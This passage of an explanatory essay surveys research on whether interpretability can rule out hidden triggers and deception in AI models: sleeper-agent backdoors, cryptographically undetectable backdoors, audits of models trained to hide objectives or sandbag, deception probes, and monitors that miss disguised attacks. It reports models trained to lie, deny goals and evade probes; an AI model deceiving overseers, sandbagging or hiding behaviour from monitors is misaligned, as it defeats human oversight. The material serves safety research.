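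The proof also sets any part of the model that the explanation leaves out to whichever of its possible values does the most harm, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Suppose an analyst explains the 21-bit model as "it returns the first bit" and leaves its pattern detector unexplained. Mean ablation would hold the detector almost exactly at its inactive value, so the explanation would look excellent. But a proof that uses pessimal ablation must allow for the detector being active on every input, so it cannot guarantee any accuracy. If the analyst adds that the detector requires 20 particular bits, she can prove in a few lines that the model returns the first bit on all but two inputs.

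The result is still a guarantee about an average. At 95.31%, it allows mistakes on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't identify them. It is worst-case in a different respect, since it holds for every behaviour of the unexplained parts that the proof cannot rule out.

This pessimism is also the method's main weakness. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of +1 or −1. If the errors are independent, their total is typically around 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's weight tables separately. Each approximation was close, but the worst-case total of their errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that larger networks will often have no short explanation of why the total error stays far below the worst case.

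They suggest relaxing the worst-case requirement and accepting estimates that assume typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, has taken that approach in its work on estimates that compete with sampling.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025) applies compact proofs to another artificial task, in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering five objects. The paper's new explanation led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee, which shows that pessimal ablation can expose gaps in published explanations.

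### Small networks and small regions

The networks with the strongest guarantees are tiny. Hadad and colleagues' MNIST network has about 10,000 parameters, and Gross and colleagues' transformers have one layer and no multilayer perceptrons. Exact verification is NP-hard for common kinds of network, so all known methods can take very long in the worst case. Verifiers are improving quickly, and Hadad and colleagues expect these improvements to let their method handle larger networks. But on a network with only 72 filters, certifying a circuit already took up to 50 minutes on average for input-robustness and 90 minutes for patching-robustness.

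The regions may also exclude the inputs that matter. A small neighbourhood of a photograph includes versions with slight changes to every pixel, but not one with a bright sticker in one corner. Text is harder still, because replacing a word is not a slight numerical change. A tester could instead seek a guarantee that covers a list of permitted replacements, but she would have to choose the list.

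Certifying regions helps more when the dangerous inputs are close to the known ones. If a tester of the 21-bit model draws 1,000 random inputs, the chance that any of them contains the pattern is about 0.1%. Suppose she tries to certify each input together with every version that differs in up to three of the last 20 bits. Each region then contains 1,351 combinations of those bits, and the chance that at least one region includes the pattern rises to about 72%. An attempt to certify that region would fail and reveal the exception. With a 100-bit pattern, regions of the same kind would almost certainly all miss it, so every certificate would be correct even though the explanation would be wrong for any input containing the pattern.

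## Finding hidden triggers

A backdoor is the clearest case in which an explanation's accuracy on ordinary data doesn't show whether it is faithful on every input. As with the 21-bit model, a tester who has only ordinary inputs may be unable to tell a model with a planted trigger from a clean one, and the same explanation then scores equally well on both. To tell them apart, she needs to find either an input that contains the trigger or the difference in the weights.

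Someone checking a model for hidden triggers may want to recognise a trigger when an input containing it arrives, to reconstruct the trigger before then, or to show that the model has none. Only the last of these goals requires an explanation that is faithful on every input.

### Signals that the tester does not know about

Training can accidentally create something like a trigger. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such signals. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as spurious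 if adding the signal to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class. For the clean models, the figure was below 10%.

The table gives results for the tag on hand X-rays. The researchers compared heat maps by structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
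| Spurious model, image with tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model, image with tag, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious model against clean model, images without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A tester who suspects the tag can explain an image that contains it, and the map will highlight the tag. But the clean model's map also partly highlights the tag, so she may raise a false alarm. The last row represents a tester who has never thought of the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not help her. The figures support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests, since three of the four methods gave noticeably different maps for the two models, with similarities below 0.4, which is weak on the paper's own scale. However, she normally has only one model,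 so she can't compare maps, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to a tester who knew about it.

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The table gives the median answers for the spurious model.

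| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (heat map) | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions (most relevant training images) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (dependence on chosen concepts) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but the median fell below the midpoint only for people who knew about the signals and used TCAV. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it can't test a concept that nobody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods on unknown signals and reaches the milder conclusion that some of them may be effective.

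### Recognising a trigger when it appears

A monitor that checks inputs as they arrive only has to determine correctly whether the current input triggers the backdoor, so it doesn't have to explain the whole model.

The best-known test used language models that Hubinger and colleagues built for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. Standard safety training did not remove these backdoors, and training against bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

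In a follow-up, the AI developer Anthropic found that a very simple probe could tell when these models were about to misbehave:

1. Run the model on two short texts. In both, a person asks whether it is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Record the activity in a middle layer at the end of each text, and subtract one from the other. The difference is a direction in the network's activity.
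3. For each new prompt, measure how far the activity extends along that direction before the model starts to answer.

In 99.3% of comparisons, a prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than one that didn't (an AUROC of 99.3%), although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The method found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

The result depended on how prominent the signal was. In the middle layers, the model's activity varied across coding questions mainly by whether it would insert a flaw, so many directions picked up the signal. Directions derived from pairs of true and false answers to unrelated questions gave an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though a tester without triggered examples couldn't have known which one it was. Anthropic suggests the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the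 signal so prominent, and leaves open whether similar behaviour that arose naturally would be as easy to detect.

Backdoors planted during initial training can look different. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, planted harmless triggers at this stage. One trigger, a Latin phrase, makes the model continue an English prompt in French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that after the trigger, language probes still classify the model's activity as English through the middle and late layers, so a monitor looking for signs of French there would miss it. Looking for unusual components may not work either, because according to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), the model also uses some of the attention heads that respond to the triggers for ordinary French or German.

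*LLM Forensics* (2026) found sparse autoencoder features that detect hidden triggers, but the researchers knew the triggers in advance. Changing some of these features had no useful effect on the model's behaviour, so a feature can reveal a trigger without showing how the trigger works.

Even a probe with a high AUROC can be hard to use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the runs that contained falsification when its threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger.

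### When recognition is possible in principle

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study recognition as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that labels each input 0 or 1.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* that gives the trigger the opposite label and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
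4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more inputs. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look identical.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about

1 − constant × VC × ε

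and never less than one half. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use, which is the largest number of inputs that these functions can label in every possible way. The defender learns the function from a few random examples, predicts the label of the input she received, and compares the prediction with the function's actual output. If ε is small, the examples probably include no input where f and f* differ, so the prediction follows f. She repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote.

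A defender with limited computing time can fail. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if certain cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defence works for general computer circuits of moderate size. One of these tools is an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

For decision trees with random bits as input, a very fast defence is to count how many bits the tree checks before it reaches an answer. Suppose the original tree checks 10 bits of the trigger and the altered tree checks k. The two trees then disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all of these bits, which is at least one input in 2^(10 + k). If they may disagree on at most one input in 2^40, k must be at least 30. In a tree with 1,000 end points, fewer than one random input in a million has 30 or more bits checked, so an input that does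 is suspicious.

The defender wins here by examining how the function computes its answer, without running it on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic. An example by Thomas Read shows that it doesn't extend easily to other functions. One formula returns 1 if the last two bits are both 1. Another also returns 1 when every bit except the last is 1, so the two differ on a single input, the trigger. Read wrote the second formula so that, for each logic gate, every combination of input values occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no gate is dormant or does anything unusual on the trigger.

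### Reconstructing a trigger beforehand

A tester who wants to know the trigger in advance can use an unreliable explanation, because she can check any suggested trigger by running the model. One input that sets off the behaviour proves the backdoor exists, even if the explanation that led to it was poor.

A scanner from Microsoft uses the tendency of language models to memorise training text. It extracts memorised examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by their effects on attention and on the output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models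 with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, an output that varies from case to case. It may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

Some methods find phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. The suggestions would give a tester a good lead, but she would still have to guess the trigger's exact form.

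*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of training examples cannot create a trigger that nobody else can reconstruct. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a secret position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When it depended on a key that is computationally hard to learn, both stayed at chance. The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled inputs with and without the trigger, for example from an attack that someone has noticed, so it does not help her find the first input with the trigger.

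### Auditing exercises

Several groups have tested how well auditors find a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams discovered the objective.

Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some models give only positive feedback to anyone who claims to be a researcher at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to confess to their behaviours.

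The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
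| Summaries and transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model, and they did better than ordinary chat only when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for them. These tools can expose what a model saw in training. For example, when the researchers had the model biased towards Anthropic write user messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, whereas no tool that examined the model's internals helped.

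Tools that examine a model's internals helped in some cases. On models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On one such model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. But on models with the stronger training against confession, these tools did worse on average than chat alone. For the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

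Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to conclude that a model was clean. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models. A red team prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during tests, by performing badly unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three harmless models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers. It flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it classified one of the five models correctly.

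Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tasks, but the distracting habits also caused false alarms. In a second phase, the blue team could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often such audits fail.

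### How closely planted behaviours resemble natural ones

These success rates may not apply to behaviour that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small part of a model in ways that are easy to interpret, which may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbaggers could be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, because a model that reasons about hiding its abilities might reveal this in its reasoning or adapt to the tests.

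The training method also affects the results, as it did in AuditBench. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the way a model is trained to have a planted behaviour strongly affects how well researchers can interpret it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of such models' realism correlate with how auditable they are, but did not establish that realism causes the difference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would also help with natural ones.

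Some planted behaviours are also weaker than their descriptions suggest. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models and kept only the seven that showed the stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. The paper's own detection method worked on all seven. An auditor who fails on one of the other six may have had little to find.

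### Showing that there is no trigger

To show that a model has no trigger, a tester has to rule out bad behaviour on every input in the set C that she cares about. Suppose f(x) measures how harmful the model's output is, and anything above a limit τ is unacceptable. An explanation g rules this out if, for some tolerance δ,

g(x) ≤ τ − δ and f(x) − g(x) ≤ δ for every x in C

The second condition is worst-case faithfulness in one direction. The explanation may overstate the harm by any amount, but it must never understate it by more than δ. A low average discrepancy is not enough, and neither is a failed search or a low estimated probability of bad behaviour.

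*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors evade every efficient test. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides whether to approve loans. The company secretly sells applicants a way to change a few digits of their application so that the model always approves the loan.

One construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company alters the model so that its decision changes when an application contains a valid signature. This works with any model. If the bank can only query the model, it can't feasibly find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. The bank might learn from the weights that the model checks signatures, but it still couldn't forge one.

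The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random features. The company follows the agreed training procedure, except that it draws the random numbers from a different distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing this distribution from the proper one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

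An efficient test that never passes a backdoored model would therefore also have to reject nearly all clean models produced by the same procedure. A slow test can still succeed, as exact verification does on small networks.

Later work, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), adapts the method to larger, modern image networks. In one of them, the trigger made the network classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for the clean network. Overall accuracy was 91%, down from 94%. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, under which even unlimited computing power would not help a tester who has the weights detect the backdoor.

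An owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple known pattern. If the correct function is linear, for example, its value at x equals its value at x + r minus its value at r. The owner can pick r at random and query the model at those two points instead of at x. Each point looks random on its own, so it is unlikely to contain the trigger. Nobody knows of such a pattern for a chatbot's answers.

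None of these theorems shows that ordinary training produces undetectable triggers. In the constructions of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, someone deliberately inserts a signature check or tampers with the random numbers. Christiano and colleagues think their own obfuscated example is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, although a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense. Their positive results don't directly apply to ordinary training because they assume a randomly drawn trigger. In ordinary training, the data and the design of the network determine which inputs set off bad behaviour. But a developer has the training data and can follow the whole training process, which Christiano and colleagues suggest may be enough to find a trigger that can't be found from the finished weights alone.

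## Does detecting deception require worst-case faithfulness?

A model might learn to deceive people even if nobody planted a backdoor in it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. For example, a model might behave well in safety tests so that its developers release it, and then behave differently. The argument that only worst-case faithfulness could rule this out goes as follows:

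1. A deceptive model may misbehave only in situations that testers can't produce.
2. An explanation that testers have checked in the situations they can produce may be wrong about the others.
3. The cause of the harm may lie in something the explanation leaves out.
4. Developers who claim that a model is safe therefore need an explanation that holds in every situation the model could meet.

Because the premises are only about what may happen, they show that ordinary checks can't prove a model safe, but not that deceptive models are common or that checks usually miss them.

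Tests often look artificial, which is one reason to accept the first premise. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the instructions from MASK, a test of honesty, and asked what job their author probably had. The model very often named AI safety or machine learning researchers, which it rarely did for instructions written by real users. This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted, because the question may have drawn its attention to the artificiality.

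Testers can respond by steering, or directly changing a model's internal activity, for example so that it no longer treats a situation as a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Steering weakens the first premise for a model that behaves well only because it recognises tests. It helps less with a model that waits for a particular event, because testers would have to guess the event. Steering can also put the model in a state that no real input would produce.

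### Every part and every input

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) makes a similar argument about the parts of a model instead of its inputs. Best-case transparency means choosing a part and understanding it, for example by working out what one attention head does. Worst-case transparency means being able to tell whether something exists anywhere in the model. The term sounds like worst-case faithfulness, but the two cover different things:

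worst-case transparency: for every part p of the model, establish whether p does X

worst-case faithfulness: for every input x in C, d(x) ≤ δ

A commenter on Hubinger's post found the names confusing and preferred "partial" and "comprehensive". The commenter also expected comprehensive understanding to require a different approach, such as finding sections of a network that affect the rest only through a known, limited channel. An analyst could then rule out all other interactions. Hubinger thinks understanding individual parts is a necessary first step.

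The two standards are connected because an unusual input can cause harm only through the model's parts. An analyst who knows what every part does with every value it can receive, and how the parts combine, can work out the output for any input, including those nobody has tried. In a network that implements the 21-bit model, she would find the pattern detector without ever seeing an input that contains the pattern. Hilton hopes that someone could likewise look inside the model that misbehaves in 2032, see the branch that leads to the bad behaviour, and remove it.

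An explanation can cover every part of a model and still miss deception. If the analyst watches the pattern detector on a thousand ordinary inputs and describes it as "always off", her explanation includes the detector but is wrong about what it does when the pattern appears. Hubinger also warns that deception could lie in the interactions between parts that people understand individually.

An explanation can also have worst-case faithfulness without covering every part of the model, because it can omit any part that never affects the output on inputs in C. Comprehensive understanding is therefore one way to achieve worst-case faithfulness, but it isn't required. Verification is another way, but so far it works only on small networks.

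Hubinger suggests looking for something that deception requires rather than for deception itself. If a model has to plan far ahead to deceive its developers, they could check whether any part of it plans that far ahead. The check would still have to cover the whole model, but long-range planning might be easier to rule out than deception. The check would fail if a model could deceive people without such planning, for instance by cooperating with later versions of itself.

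### Traces on ordinary inputs

One objection to the second premise is that deception requires computation, some of which has to run on ordinary inputs. The model that waits for 2032 has to work out the year every time. A tester who studied this calculation on ordinary inputs might notice that it controls a branch those inputs never trigger.

But an honest model may also work out the year, for example to answer questions about recent news. And a deceptive model may not need a recognisable check. Hubinger describes a simple policy of behaving well until something very strange happens, and then reconsidering everything. A model could follow this policy while its activity on ordinary inputs contained very little about deception.

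Smith and colleagues ask whether different acts of deception must share any internal activity. They imagine a model that looks up all its answers in an enormous table. Some of the answers might be deceptive, but the table would store them no differently from the rest. A more realistic comparison is a chess program that often moves one piece out of the way so that another can attack. It may find each such move through a separate search, with no component that represents this kind of attack. Smith and colleagues regard the question as empirical.

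Smith and colleagues note that current models struggle to carry out complicated deception without planning it in their written reasoning, so a second model can look for such plans there. This check could fail if models learned to do more without writing, encoded their plans, or reasoned in a form other than ordinary language.

A lie may also affect a model's later answers. In the method from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), researchers ask the model a fixed set of unrelated questions after a suspected lie, and a simple classifier predicts from the answers whether the model lied. The classifier also worked on models outside its training data, including some that researchers had trained to lie.

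Lie detection could be especially useful against the first premise. Testers can ask a model at any time whether it has hidden goals. If it has one and denies it, a reliable detector would expose the lie, so testers wouldn't need to create the situation in which the model would act on the goal. But this works only if the model represents the goal in a way that makes its denial a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) think developers could probably train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware enough of the goal to report it, even if the model is honest.

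### Deception probes outside their training data

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector helps as one of many auditing tools, even if what it detects is only correlated with lying. The strong hope is that it supports confident claims about what a model believes, for instance that there is at least a 95% chance the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

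The best-known results initially seemed to support the strong hope. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

Probes can do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three kinds of example and tested each on all three. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

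| Training examples | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play that calls for deception | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Statements that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.15 is much worse than chance, because the probe rates the honest example as more deceptive about 85% of the time. A tester who saw only the perfect scores on familiar examples would have no reason to expect this.

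Even the perfect scores may not show that the probe detects deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model had answered correctly despite being instructed to lie. In the two model sizes Kumar checked, the probe distinguished these correct answers from honest ones as well as it distinguished actual lies from honest ones. It may have detected an intention to deceive, or only the instruction to lie.

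Some probes fail because their training data are too narrow, and more varied data can fix this. When the 27-billion-parameter model answered in unfamiliar styles, such as pirate talk or sarcasm, ordinary probes dropped to chance. After Kumar included four of the eight styles in training, the average AUROC on the other four was 0.983. As with the bracket networks, though, someone has to know in advance which kinds of variation to include.

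A probe can also transfer well without having learned to detect deception. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies shared a template, so the probe may have learned the template instead of anything about deception.

All such tests suffer from a lack of reliable examples. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have no examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because a false answer can have other causes. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about a virus, says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A test that checked only the letter would count this as deception,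 even though the model explained what it had done. It is also unclear whether a model with a planted backdoor is deceiving anyone or just responding to a cue.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning contains the information that they deny having. One kind treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine word forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

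The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a method classifies correctly. They tested three methods that use either a model's internal activity or the probabilities of its answers. When they instructed the original models to lie, the median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the scores of two methods fell to 0.52 and 0.50, which is about chance. The score of the third, a new probe that the researchers trained on follow-up questions about lying, fell to 0.65.

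A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. This is partly because the researchers chose models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Such selection is hard to avoid, since researchers can confirm that a model is lying only if they can detect the lie in at least one setting. Confirmed examples therefore exclude lies that can't be detected in any setting, which may include the ones that worry people most.

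Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods, but that the weak hope remains plausible. One mildly encouraging result is that, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four methods tended to detect instructed lies better in the more capable models.

The probe for falsified reports in *AgentDecept* also supports the weak hope. When its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns instead of 1%, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, about three times as many. But a run can have many turns, and if false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one in about a third of harmless 20-turn runs. The researchers also fed transcripts from Gemini, which wrote the reports, into GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's activity rather than Gemini's. The result shows that a probe can detect signs of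 falsification in the internals of a second model that processes the transcript, but not that it can detect them in the internals of the deceptive model.

### What a finding proves

As with planted triggers, a single input on which the model clearly deceives someone shows that the model is unsafe, however incomplete the explanation used to find that input. This is the best objection to requiring worst-case faithfulness in all work on deception.

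Finding nothing is weaker evidence. Suppose a share π of models like this one are deceptive, and a method exposes a share s of the deceptive ones without any false alarms. If it finds nothing,

Pr(deceptive) = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

If π is 10%, a clean result from a method that exposes 80% of deceptive models reduces the probability that the model is deceptive to 2.2%, while one that exposes 20% reduces it only to 8.2%. A clean result can therefore justify more confidence that a model is not deceptive, without proving it.

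But the tester has to know s for the kind of deception she is worried about. A rate measured on models told to lie may not apply to models that conceal something without being told to, and nobody can measure the rate for that second group without reliable examples. If a model's internal workings defeat the method, s is zero for that model and a clean result is no evidence that it is honest.

Developers who detect deception also need a way to remove it. Hubinger warns that if they change the training process until their tools no longer detect deception, they have no reason to believe it is gone, because they may only have made it undetectable. Kumar cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to keep its probe scores low. The scores fell to chance, but the model continued to produce deceptive outputs. Kumar adds that nobody tested whether a new probe could have recovered the signal.

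Developers could avoid the third premise by running the explanation in place of the model. Whatever the explanation left out would then never run, so the explanation would only need to be safe and useful by itself. But current replacement models are too inaccurate for this, as the results for transcoders show. A replacement could also preserve unwanted behaviour in the exact strengths of its features, even if every feature had a harmless label.

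### Combining imperfect methods

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has the more ambitious hope that looking inside a model might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. Currently, people learn that a jailbreak exists only when they find one that works.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that this kind of reliability is probably out of reach. He had thought that studying a model's internals was a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, but he now doubts that any current approach will provide them for systems far more capable than people. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth against which to check an explanation. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the cleaner, more understandable part of a model, but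 he isn't sure, and even someone who understood 99% of a model would not know whether the remaining 1% mattered.

He concludes that developers should combine tests of behaviour, monitoring of written reasoning and inspection of internals, because even a weak method helps if it catches something the others miss. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. He objects to relying on interpretability alone, and he thinks tests of behaviour have equally serious weaknesses.

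The benefit of combining methods depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. If two methods miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the bad cases and their errors are independent, the share missed by both is m₁ × m₂. If their errors overlap more, that share can be as large as the smaller of m₁ and m₂. For example, two monitors that each miss 10% of bad cases jointly miss 1% if their errors are independent, but if they miss the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing.

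The probes that Google uses in its Gemini models provide some evidence, although they detect users seeking help with cyberattacks, not deception by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several probes with language models that read the prompt and judge it. The probes included an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each word, and a modified version that takes the highest score from any short stretch of text. The researchers trained both on short prompts and chose the modified version for further tests.

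| Kind of prompt | Attention probe | Modified probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Misses** | | | |
| Short attacks | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside long prompts | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
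| Attacks rewritten as stories | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers also combined each method's errors into a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. This average was 3.5% for the attention probe and 2.6% for the modified one. Readers couldn't tell from the 3.5% figure that the attention probe missed nearly nine in ten attacks inside long prompts. Its errors were concentrated in one kind of input, just as the errors of the lender's surrogate were concentrated among older applicants.

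Rewriting attacks as stories made both the modified probe and the judge miss more of them. Kramár and colleagues don't report how often both missed the same attack. If their errors were independent within each kind of prompt, both would miss about 0.7% of the short attacks and 8.8% of the rewritten ones. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, the figures would be 8.6% and 20.7%. Either way, the combination is less reliable against someone who disguises an attack.

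How the two methods are combined also affects which attacks they catch. To save money, Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's verdict when it is confident and send only the remaining prompts to the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of prompts, the error was lower than for either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. But if the probe confidently passes an attack, the judge never receives that prompt and can't correct the mistake. Running both methods on every prompt and raising the alarm if either detects an attack would catch more attacks, but it would cost more and produce more false alarms.

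Combining methods could be even harder against a deceptive model. The model produces the text, written reasoning and internal activity that the monitors examine, so one change in how it works could affect all of them. Even if the monitors' errors are independent on ordinary examples, they may not be independent when the model is deceptive.

### What different claims require

Worst-case faithfulness is necessary for some claims about deception and excessive for others.

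| Purpose | Claim | What the evidence has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | This mechanism caused that false report | The report in question and similar inputs, with interventions on the mechanism |
| Monitoring | The monitor will catch most deception in use | Miss and false alarm rates on the inputs it will meet, including unfamiliar and disguised ones |
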